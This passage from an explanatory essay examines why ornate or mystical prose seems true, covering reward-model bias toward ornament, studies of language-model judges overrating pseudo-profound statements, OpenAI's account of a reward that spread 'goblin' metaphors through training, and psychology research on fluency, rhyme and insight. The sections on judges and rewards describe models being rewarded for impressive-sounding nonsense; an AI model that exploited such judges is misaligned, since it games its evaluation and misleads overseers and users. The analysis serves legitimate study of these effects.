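The plain answer scores 0.2 higher on quality and 0.7 lower on ornament, so the ornate answer wins once β exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. At β = 0.4, the worse answer wins even though quality counts two and a half times as much as ornament. But the bias changes the result only when the two answers are fairly close in quality. If the ornate answer's quality were 0.5, it would score 0.86 overall and lose.

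Training could make a model write ornate prose most of the time even if judges only slightly prefer it. Reward models commonly use 1/(1 + e^−d) as the chance that one answer beats another, where d is the difference between their rewards. With the difference of 0.08 at β = 0.4, judges would choose the ornate answer only 52% of the time. But training pushes the model towards higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best balance multiplies the original odds of the ornate answer by e^(d/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally wrote the ornate answer 10% of the time, it would end up writing it about 35% of the time with λ = 0.05 and about 86% with λ = 0.02. Real training only approximates this result.

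A reward model can also learn a bias toward ornate prose from judges who don't have one. If the ornate answers in the training comparisons happen to be better, the model could learn to reward ornament even though the judges were choosing for substance. To measure the judges' own bias, researchers need pairs of answers with the same substance but different styles. Quality then cancels out, and the logarithm of the odds that the more ornate answer wins equals β, the strength of the bias, times the difference in ornament. If the more ornate answer won 60% of pairs with a difference of 0.7, β would be about 0.58.

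### Profoundness ratings by language models

An automated judge can pass on a preference for ornate prose only if it has that preference. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) tested several models on pseudo-profound statements, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." They based the design on an earlier study in which 198 people rated statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The models rated the same 30 pseudo-profound statements, along with ten mundane and ten motivational ones. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times because a model's answers vary.

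People rated the pseudo-profound statements 2.56 on average. The average for the models was 3.70, which appears to be GPT-4's figure, since the paper's main text gives detailed statistics only for that model. The researchers also wrote 60 new pseudo-profound statements, half by the original procedure and half by swapping words between the old ones. These received similar ratings, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the published statements having been in the models' training data.

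Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat a rating of 3 as the boundary of profoundness, and conclude that people recognised the statements as shallow while most models did not. But on the rating scale, 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 meant "fairly profound", so the average person still found some depth in the nonsense. The 1.14-point gap between people and the model is sounder evidence, because it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

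Both people and GPT-4 rated mundane statements lowest and motivational ones highest, with the pseudo-profound ones in between. The models differed in which statements they overrated.

| Model | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher for all three kinds of statement |
| Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B | Higher only for pseudo-profound statements |
| Llama-2 13B, with and without RLHF | Higher, most of all for pseudo-profound statements |
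| Tk-Instruct 11B | Lower, even for motivational statements |

These differences would matter in training, where the reward depends on how answers compare. GPT-4's excess did not vary significantly between the kinds of statement, and an equal amount added to every score cancels out when a judge compares two answers. Vicuna and Flan-T5 added points only to the nonsense, which would change the comparison in the same way as β in the toy score. GPT-4's gap of 1.14 points is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests of a bias that training would pass on. But even a judge that agreed exactly with people would favour the nonsense, because people also rated it above the mundane statements.

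When the prompt included one or three examples, GPT-4's ratings of the pseudo-profound statements fell until they no longer differed significantly from people's. Its ratings of the other statements stayed about the same, so it could evidently separate nonsense from motivational sayings more sharply than it did by default. The other models improved much less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference, but Herrera-Berg and colleagues describe having each model produce a single token, the rating itself. If they did this with the reasoning prompts too, the models could not write out any reasoning, and the test could not show whether reasoning helps.

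The study also hints that RLHF makes the problem worse. Llama-2 gave higher ratings with RLHF than without it, and Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models too credulous. But this comparison covers only one pair of models. Tk-Instruct, which was trained on more than 1,600 tasks, including some on common sense, gave lower ratings than people did, so further training can also lower ratings.

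### Heilig's street scene

GPT-4 and Llama-2 are several generations old, but Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a related weakness in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star. He asked the models to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. The first was plain: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera."

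Heilig then made the scene increasingly strange by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods in Germanic myth, and the eschaton is the end of the world in theology. This version no longer mentions the man or his street, and it doesn't describe anything a reader could picture.

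The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on, which let a model work through a problem before answering. This is a stronger test of reasoning than asking for it in a prompt and then collecting a single number. It suggests that the higher ratings aren't just the result of answering too quickly.

The Star doesn't report the scores, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether the ratings rose with every step. The research had also not yet been peer reviewed. The plain scene is a weak baseline, since a critic would have good reason to give three flat sentences a low mark for literary quality. A comparison with well-written sentences about the same street would show whether the models can distinguish good ornate prose from bad or give high ratings to anything that looks literary.

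The nonsense is not necessarily a failure in a literary text, because readers accept broken syntax and impossible images in experimental poetry. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) points out that the meaning of a creative work depends partly on who readers think wrote it, and why. A reader who believed that a poet had written the line about the eschaton might look for a meaning in it and find one. This defence is much weaker when models judge reasoning. Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate it, and the additions distorted their evaluations, sometimes making them more favourable and sometimes less.

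Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that GPT described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and changed the model to recognise the phrases. They may also have entered later training text by accident. In either case, a model that recognises the phrases could pass the test and still overrate nonsense it has not seen before.

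### What automated judges reward

*What is Good?* (2026) examined 30 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while reasoning) from a model that was judging the quality of writing. These give some idea of the model's criteria. It used words such as "masterful", "evocative" and "controlled" for the best texts, and "casual" or "basic" for the worst. The best and worst texts differed most in their scores for craft (5.2 points), then depth (4.6 points). Clear and accurate news writing got 6 out of 10, while literary writing that took aesthetic risks got 9 or 10.

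*What is Good?* concludes that the model gave more weight to signs of deliberate choice than to correctness. Heilig's nonsense is full of such signs, because unusual phrases like "haemorrhaging corpus" look deliberate. A model that treats unusual words as proof of deliberate choice would not mark them down for being meaningless. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it on nonsense, and a reasoning trace may not show what determined a score.

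The model's reasoning was also 25% longer when it classified a text wrongly. Harder texts probably caused both the extra reasoning and the errors, so this does not show that reasoning made the judgements worse. But a judgement can still be wrong when the reasoning behind it is long, which fits Heilig's finding that the effect persisted even with reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that automated judges favour text that sounds like their own. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides evidence against this. An automated judge preferred stories by two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to stories by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't use extended reasoning. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, which also served as a judge, to measure each story's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between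 at each step.

| Model | Mean perplexity of its stories |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.1 |

The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, so a judge that favoured familiar text would have chosen the other story. Length is not an obvious explanation either, because GPT-5's stories averaged 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's, while DeepSeek-R1's averaged 95 words longer than DeepSeek-V3's.

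The unpredictable stories may have been better, since good fiction avoids the obvious word. But nonsense is also hard to predict, and a judge that treats unpredictability as a sign of quality would reward both. Perplexity doesn't measure ornament, though, and the preferred prose was not always more elaborate, since GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's.

An automated judge can agree with people across a whole set of texts and still be biased towards one kind of text. In Herrera-Berg and colleagues' study, the models' ratings of statements correlated with people's, but most of the models overrated the nonsensical ones. Developers sometimes cite agreement with people to defend automated judges, and *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* notes that this agreement is growing for creative work, although concerns about bias remain.

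### OpenAI's goblins

Unlike these studies, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows a judge's preference through training into the finished model, though only for one small feature of style. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. The company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and became even more common with GPT-5.4.

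"Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, produced only 2.5% of the chatbot's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Nerdy's instructions asked for a playful, wise mentor who loved truth and critical thinking and undercut pretension with playful language.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, though that figure doesn't show by how much. OpenAI also does not state whether the reward came from people's choices or from an automated judge. The developers wanted playfulness and had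 unknowingly rewarded one sign of it, just as a reward with too large a β rewards ornament along with quality.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, so users who had never chosen a playful style could still see some of it. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per thousand answers with the instructions, they might rise from one to almost two per thousand without them.

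OpenAI describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model uses it more often. Developers then use the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and the tic becomes more likely again. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Heilig warned that a preference for nonsense could pass from one version to the next as models judge each other's work, and reported seeing this in his tests.

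OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward for mentioning creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins. The account does not include an experiment that trained the same model with and without the reward, which would be the most direct proof of the cause. But the reward favoured these mentions, which were concentrated in one personality and spread during training, and all of this suggests that the reward was responsible.

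### From ornament to mystical speech

The goblins show that a reward can make a model more figurative without anyone intending it. But they were playful, and OpenAI reports nothing religious about them. A reward for striking images does not particularly favour cosmic unity over film noir, so it explains literary excess better than it explains the content of the mystical conversations between copies of Claude. It also doesn't give reason to expect that the copies would write almost nothing at the end of those conversations, as they did. The work on the Assistant Axis also found an association with spiritual speakers in base models, before any reward for style.

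Many pseudo-profound statements, such as the one about consciousness and coherence, use the vocabulary of those conversations. Depth was among the qualities that most separated high scores from low ones in *What is Good?*, and most of the models that Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested overrated the depth of nonsense. If developers used a judge that rewarded depth and overrated it in nonsense, training could favour mystical language in particular. This inference combines results from different models and tasks, and neither study trained a model on such a judge's scores.

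High ratings for ornate text also don't show that an automated judge treats it as true. Herrera-Berg and colleagues asked how profound a statement was, and Heilig asked about literary quality. A model could rate the line about the eschaton nine out of ten and still correctly classify it as making no claim. Using such ratings as a general reward could still reduce accuracy. If q in the toy score were the share of an answer's claims that are correct, then at β = 0.4 training would favour an answer with 60% of its claims correct over one with 80%, even though the judge had classified no false claim as true.

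Heilig's experiment with arguments comes closer to testing judgements of correctness. Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, told AFP that the effect could leave processes with little human oversight open to exploitation. He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions, where an author might gain from adding impressive nonsense. But he also doubted that people are very different from language models in this respect.

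## Why wording can change whether a claim seems true

Shevlin's doubt that people differ much from language models has some support in psychology. In experiments that varied the look, sound or wording of statements, people were readier to call a statement true when it was easy to read, rhymed, or came with a sudden feeling of insight. They also found depth in sentences with no clear meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for ease. The text in these experiments came from human writers or from programs that combine words at random, so applying the results to language models is an inference.

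In some of the experiments, participants judged whether a statement was true, while in others they rated how profound or credible it was, or how intelligent its author seemed. Finding a statement profound is different from believing it, as when a reader is moved by a line of scripture but doesn't think it is true.

### Ease of reading

Many things affect processing fluency, including the contrast between text and background, the font, the handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*). None of these affects whether a statement is true, so researchers can vary them while keeping the claim the same.

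In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in coloured text on a white background. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. Participants called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

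The usual explanation is that people misinterpret how easy a statement is to take in. Someone who can't remember where Osorno is has to judge a statement about its location mostly by how the statement feels. People take in familiar things more easily, so ease feels like a sign of knowledge, even when it comes from the colour of the letters.

The effect was small, with a standardized size (d) of 0.13. This is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If judgements followed bell curves, a randomly chosen easy statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) also found that higher contrast made statements seem truer.

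Repetition has a stronger effect. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) give the example of a claim that in Malaya, if a man goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. People rate the claim as truer when they hear it a second time. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect at 0.49, or about 64% on the same measure. But people in these experiments encounter a whole statement again after an interval, so repeating a phrase within a single chatbot reply may not have the same effect.

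Exactly what people respond to is less clear. Unkelbach and colleagues point out that easy processing is pleasant, so people may take the pleasant feeling, rather than the ease itself, as a sign of truth. The link between ease and truth also seems to be partly learned. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found the link easier to reverse when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition.

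The legibility of a statement about geography has no bearing on whether it is true. If legible text makes people accept more true and false statements alike, it changes their response bias but not their discernment. The harm then depends on how many of the statements are false.

### Rhyming sayings

Rhyme is one way that wording can make a sentence easier to take in. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. Some participants saw a rhyming original, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals". Others saw a version with nearly the same meaning but no rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People judged the rhyming sayings more accurate.

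The sayings had to be unfamiliar because familiarity itself makes a saying more persuasive. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) describe students who rated a well-known saying about opposites attracting as more accurate than a new sentence with the same meaning. The saying has kept its reputation despite contrary research and the equally well-known saying that birds of a feather flock together. *If It Talks Like the Truth*, in The American Scholar, points out that people may also reason deliberately that a saying must have lasted for a reason. The researchers therefore collected 30 rhyming sayings that neither they nor the participants knew, and replaced the last word of each with a synonym. For example, "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches".

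In the 1999 paper, participants judged rhyming sayings more accurate than versions in which a replacement word removed the rhyme, even though they found both equally easy to understand. This suggests that the advantage came from the sound of the sayings, and not from the replacement words making the unrhymed versions less clear.

When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh warned participants to distinguish a saying's meaning from its poetic qualities, the rhyming versions lost some of their advantage in perceived accuracy. This is good evidence that people had been mistaking the appeal of the wording for the accuracy of the claim. If they had thought the rhyming version said something more accurate, the warning would have given them no reason to change their minds. However, the warning may not have removed the effect entirely. The experiment also doesn't show whether rhyme worked only by making the sayings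 easier to process. Rhyme is typical of proverbs, so an unfamiliar rhyming sentence may also sound like traditional wisdom.

Menninghaus and colleagues (2015) studied sayings that combined rhyme, metre (a regular rhythm) and brevity. These features made the sayings' sound easier to process but their meaning harder to understand, perhaps because short, rhythmic sentences leave out words that would have made them clearer. The gain in ease from the sound outweighed the loss in clarity, and people also preferred the poetic versions for persuading someone. But choosing a sentence to persuade others is different from believing it, so the study supports McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's explanation more than their finding about judged accuracy.

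### Pseudo-profound statements

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* that many people do not dismiss sentences they cannot understand, so ease of understanding cannot be all that matters. They used statements made by arranging buzzwords at random in grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". No one had meant anything by these statements, so participants who found them profound could not have been detecting an intended message.

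Participants rated how profound they found nonsense statements, conventional sayings such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements. People who gave the nonsense high ratings tended to rely more on intuition than on reflection, and to believe more in the supernatural. These traits were less closely related to ratings of the sayings and mundane statements, whereas a general tendency to give high ratings would have produced similar relationships for all three. These correlations do not show that intuitive thinking causes people to see depth in nonsense.

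Pennycook and colleagues suggest that a bias towards accepting statements as true is part of the explanation. On this account, people first assume a sentence is meaningful, and some never check whether it is. This resembles response bias, but the profundity ratings don't show how many participants believed the sentences they rated. Someone might give "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" four out of five because they like how it sounds, even if they couldn't name a fact they had learned from it.

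### The guru effect

The statements in Pennycook's experiments came without an impressive author. Obscurity is normally a fault in writing, but Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that when readers admire an author as an intellectual guru, they often find writing they don't understand profound. He explains that readers who trust an author assume a difficult passage is worth understanding, so when they fail to understand it, they blame themselves or the difficulty of the idea.

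An invented example shows how trust could reverse the effect of obscurity. Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of passages on some subject contain a deep idea, and that 60% of the deep ones are hard to follow. The reader expects a revered teacher to put simple ideas simply, so that only 10% of the teacher's shallow passages would be hard to follow. For an unknown writer, the reader puts this figure at 70%. After meeting an obscure passage, the reader can work out the chance that it contains a deep idea:

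- from the teacher: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%
- from the unknown writer: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 27%

The same obscure wording raises the estimate from 30% to 72% when it comes from the teacher and lowers it slightly when it comes from the stranger. The reasoning is sound in both cases, so any mistake is in assuming that the teacher would never express a shallow idea obscurely.

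Readers who assume that a passage they can't understand is profound have no way to discover that it is shallow. Sperber argues that admiration for a work can therefore grow across a population well beyond what the work deserves. Admirers give newcomers another reason to trust the author, and newcomers who then admire what they don't understand add to the author's reputation. His paper is a theoretical argument about profundity, and a follower can find a teacher's words deep without being able to say which claims in them are true.

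### A scientist and a spiritual guru

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) took up Sperber's idea and tested whether nonsense seems more credible when it comes from some authorities than from others. They made their statements with the New Age Bullshit Generator, a program that combines spiritual buzzwords, and attributed them to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. They asked 10,195 people from 24 countries to rate the statements' credibility on a seven-point scale.

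Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people in all 24 countries, at every level of religiosity, found a scientist more credible than a spiritual guru, even when the wording was spiritual. The gap was smaller among more religious participants, because religiosity was more strongly associated with the guru's credibility than with the scientist's. Separate survey data on trust from 143 countries showed a similar pattern.

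The experiment is large, and it shows that the source of a meaningless sentence can change how credible people find it. It is weaker evidence for the guru effect, Sperber's claim that people think more highly of some writing because they can't understand it. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare an obscure statement with a clear one from the same source. A credibility rating also doesn't establish that anyone accepted the statement as true. People may have meant only that the scientist probably had something sensible in mind.

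The finding suggests that when a chatbot writes mystical text, how readers see the chatbot could affect the text's credibility as much as the vocabulary does. Some readers may see the chatbot as a scientific instrument and others as a spiritual guide. Hoogeveen and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Needlessly long words

In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates reported in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. There are reasons to expect this to work. People with large vocabularies are more intelligent on average, and readers who assume an author writes as simply as possible may conclude that difficult prose contains a difficult idea. Readers who have struggled through a text may also want to believe it was worth the effort.

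Oppenheimer tested the strategy in five experiments with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, he took six personal statements from applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other four, readers rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

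| Participants | What made the text harder | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Longest synonyms in an application essay | 0.67 (admission) | −2.1 (admission) |
| 39, half told that the author was Descartes | More complex translation of a paragraph by Descartes | 6.5 if named, 4.7 if anonymous | 5.6 if named, 4.0 if anonymous |
| 85 | Long words of a sociology abstract, compared with a simplified version | 4.80 | 4.26 |
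| 51 | Difficult font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 27 | Faint print from a printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the first four experiments, the harder text scored lower. In the first, this could have been because swapping words by a mechanical rule made the essays clumsy. The third experiment is a useful check on this because it swapped words to simplify a sociology abstract, and the simplified version still scored higher.

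The individual results are less certain than their agreement suggests. Oppenheimer reports the effects of complexity in the first two experiments as significant at the 5% level, but his test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The result for the sociology abstract is almost exactly at the 5% threshold, and the font result is significant only on a one-sided test. He also tested whether difficulty of reading explained the lower scores, but found statistically reliable evidence for this only in the first experiment. Ease of reading is therefore a plausible explanation for the effect of long words, but probably not the only one.

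The result reversed when the print was faint. Readers could see that the printer caused the difficulty, and Oppenheimer argues that they tried to correct for it and overcorrected. The warning about rhyme seems to have worked similarly, by pointing out something that affected the reader's experience but had nothing to do with the claim. If this is right, readers may forgive difficulty in a poem, where they expect it, but hold the same difficulty against an application essay, though no experiment here compared the two.

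The Descartes experiment is the most relevant to the guru effect. Every participant had read some Descartes in a required course, and seeing his name raised their ratings considerably. But readers who saw his name preferred the simpler translation by about as much as readers who didn't. This differs from the invented calculation above, which would predict that complexity helps a revered teacher.

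Sperber's account could still be right despite this result, because it concerns text that readers fail to understand. The students could probably work out what Descartes meant in either translation, and Oppenheimer suggests that they may have understood the complex words and made the effort to reach the content. Readers have to understand a text to see how much of its difficulty was unnecessary, because otherwise they have no simpler version of the idea to compare it with. Oppenheimer also thinks that the effect depends on what people believe about difficult prose, and expects the effect to reverse in readers who believe that cleverer authors write that way.

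### Induced insight

A sudden feeling of insight can make a claim more convincing even when the feeling didn't come from the claim. In *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020), 300 people read statements in which one word was an anagram. *Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (Warren, 2019) gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Participants had 20 seconds to solve the anagram before they saw the answer. They then reported whether they had an "aha" moment and rated how true the statement was.

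Half of the 26 statements were true. The one about the Cocos Islands is false because the islands belong to Australia. Participants solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an aha moment on 39% of trials. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still if they had also felt an aha moment. This happened with both true and false statements, so the feeling seems to have made participants more willing to accept claims in general.

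Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) then studied claims that nobody can prove. For *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, they wrote 15 statements about the nature of the world, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", and scrambled the last word of each. Participants rated how true the statements were on a scale from 1 to 12. The average rating was 7.21 when they had an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. In a second sample of 1,500 people, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. Because readers can't check these statements, they are closer than the facts about islands to what a model says in a mystical conversation.

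Solving an anagram makes a sentence feel complete and easy, so the effect might be another case of processing fluency. Laukkonen and colleagues give two reasons to think fluency doesn't fully explain it. Among correctly solved anagrams, the statements still seemed truer when participants had an aha moment. And people who were given anagrams rated statements as truer on average than people who read the complete sentences, although the anagrams made reading harder. The second comparison is less reliable because the researchers excluded participants who solved no anagrams or felt no aha moments. This left 443 people in the anagram group and 807 in the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

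A further experiment addressed this problem by giving everyone anagrams. The average truth rating was 6.94 when participants solved the anagram within the claim, and 5.98 when they solved it separately and saw the claim ten seconds later. Two other groups, who solved anagrams only after rating the claims, averaged 5.97 and 5.90. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the insight has to come at the same time as the claim to make it seem truer. But the first two groups also had different tasks. People in the first finished the claim themselves, while those in the second solved a word on its own and then read a complete sentence. Finishing a sentence may make it more convincing even without a moment of insight, and testing this would require an experiment that varies the delay and the task separately.

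Aha moments are also hard to study because researchers can't assign them at random. Participants reported them after rating the claim, so some may have reported one because the claim had seemed true. Aha moments were similarly common for the most and least believable claims, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Trusting an aha moment is usually reasonable, because aha moments accompany correct solutions more often than wrong ones. They can therefore help people decide which of their own ideas to pursue. But people err when they transfer the feeling from the anagram to the claim, and the feeling can also mislead them about the anagram itself. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022), Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues first exposed people to related words and then gave them anagrams that resembled a word they now expected. Participants had aha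 moments about the wrong answer, though these felt weaker than those for correct answers. In *The illusion of insight* (2023), Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues report that detailed warnings reduced such false insights but did not prevent them.

A reader of mystical prose who suddenly sees what a metaphor might mean may take the satisfaction as evidence for whatever the passage claims. The mathematician John Nash, whom Laukkonen and colleagues quote, gave a similar reason for having believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. He took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones. But the experiments by Laukkonen's team used anagrams, so it isn't known whether metaphors have the same effect on how true a claim seems.

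### Ritual speech

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch gave a different account of solemn language in *Symbols, Song, Dance and Features of Articulation* (1974). He drew on the ceremonies and formal oratory of the Merina people of Madagascar, and asked why listeners so rarely challenge the speaker on such occasions.

In everyday talk, speakers can choose almost any word, grammatical structure, intonation or order of topics. Formal oratory restricts all of these. The speaker uses a limited vocabulary, keeps to a set order, and takes illustrations from approved sources such as proverbs or scripture. As the choices narrow, the speaker can say less about the particular case, and listeners have fewer acceptable ways to answer. They can go along with the whole performance or refuse it, but they can hardly object to a single statement in it. Song is the extreme case, because the words and the tune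 are both fixed and listeners cannot argue with them.

Bloch concludes that formal speech is much less able to state propositions but better able to do things, such as confer a blessing or confirm an elder's authority. His theory therefore predicts that people will dispute formal speech less, not that they will believe it more. A person who joins in a prayer, for example, may never have judged whether its sentences are true. Formality alone doesn't prevent dispute, since lawyers contradict each other in highly formal language. Much of the force Bloch describes comes from the occasion and the status of the people present.

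A chatbot can imitate the wording of ritual without the social setting that discourages people from challenging it. When a reply begins "Hear, O Seeker", the user can still type "What's your source for that?" without risk of offending an elder. Bloch's theory might apply better to users who answer in the same style, since someone writing in blessings and invocations has given up the ordinary phrases for asking about evidence. This extends Bloch's argument, and no experiment described here tested it.

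### Easy words and obscure meanings

The evidence for ease and for obscurity mostly concerns different parts of reading. Colour and rhyme affect how easily a reader takes in the words, whereas pseudo-profound statements are obscure in meaning but can be easy to read. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" has four familiar words in a simple grammatical order, but it is hard to say what would have to happen for it to be true. Menninghaus and colleagues found a milder form of this combination of easy wording and obscure meaning in poetic sayings.

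Mystical prose can seem true because its rhythm and repetition make it easy to take in, and its vagueness lets readers find a deep meaning in it. The following table lists the features of such prose, their likely effects, and how much each effect has to do with truth.

| Feature | Likely effect on a reader | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme and metre | The sound is easy to process | Judged accuracy, for rhyme |
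| Repeated claims | The claim feels familiar | Judged truth, for whole statements met again later |
| Abstract words with no clear meaning | The reader supposes a deep meaning | Profundity |
| Respected speaker | The reader gives nonsense the benefit of the doubt | Credibility |
| Images or riddles that the reader solves | A feeling of insight spreads to the claim | Judged truth, with anagrams instead of images |
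| Fixed ritual form | The listener has fewer ways to object | Theory only |
| Long words for simple ideas | Reading is hard and the author seems less able | The author's intelligence |

The ritual version of the vitamin C claim combines several of these. Its repeated sentences are easy to follow and state the trial result correctly, so if their rhythm makes the result seem truer, the reader ends up closer to the facts. The last clause, that Winter keeps its own Count, is just as easy to read but has no clear meaning. The sentences before it could make it seem truer too, even though it makes no claim that could be accurate.

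Obscure writing is most likely to backfire when the difficulty lies in the words themselves, when readers can tell that the underlying idea is simple, and when nothing about the author or genre excuses the difficulty. Application essays full of thesaurus words meet all these conditions. Heilig's sentence about the eschaton, which OpenAI's models rated above a plain street scene, at least partly meets them. Its vocabulary is difficult from the first word, and Oppenheimer's results suggest that many people would think less of its author. A reader who thought an admired poet wrote it might be more forgiving.

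## How the form of a model's answer changes its judged accuracy

Researchers studying chatbot answers have mostly varied the setting of the text, such as the page it appears on or how it arrives on the screen, and kept the wording plain and factual. In several of these experiments, a conversational setting made false answers seem more accurate but did little or nothing for true ones. These results apply to mystical wording only by analogy.

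### Four health texts in three formats

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, gave 405 people four health texts in Polish. Each participant was randomly assigned to see all four as online articles, as conversations with ChatGPT or as posts on a discussion forum. The researchers matched content and length across the formats as closely as they could. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible). The researchers defined credibility as how true the content seemed, so the ratings measure perceived accuracy.

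A fact-checking service rated two of the texts true. They said that warm foot baths help against fever and that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The two false texts promoted urine as a medical treatment and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

| Format | True texts | False texts | All texts | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0.99 |
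| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.02 | 0.37 |

The researchers had predicted that the chat format would raise credibility overall, but it scored just 0.15 points above the article, a difference that could be due to chance. The forum had the highest average, which was significantly higher than the article's but not significantly higher than the chat's.

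People rated the false texts 0.38 points more accurate in the chat format and 0.66 points more accurate in the forum format than in the article. The format made no detectable difference to ratings of the true texts.

This looks like a loss of discernment. If the chat format had only changed response bias, making people readier to accept whatever they read, ratings of the true texts should have risen too. They had plenty of room to rise, since their averages were just above the middle of the scale. The second reader in the earlier invented example showed a similar pattern, accepting more false answers in the ornate style but no more true ones. Participants could still tell true from false in every format, but the gap between their ratings of true and false texts was about half as large in the chat as in the article, and smaller still in the forum.

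The gap is a difference between average ratings, and Higham and colleagues showed that such a difference also depends on how people use the scale. Scale use is unlikely to explain the differences in the gap between formats, because the ratings were spread about equally widely in all three, and slightly less widely for the article, which had the largest gap.

It is harder to say which feature of the formats caused the difference. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons. The forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested expertise in health, which could explain some of its high score. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that fluent, conversational language can hide errors, but the article used much the same language. They also suggest that people read articles more carefully, but they did not measure this.

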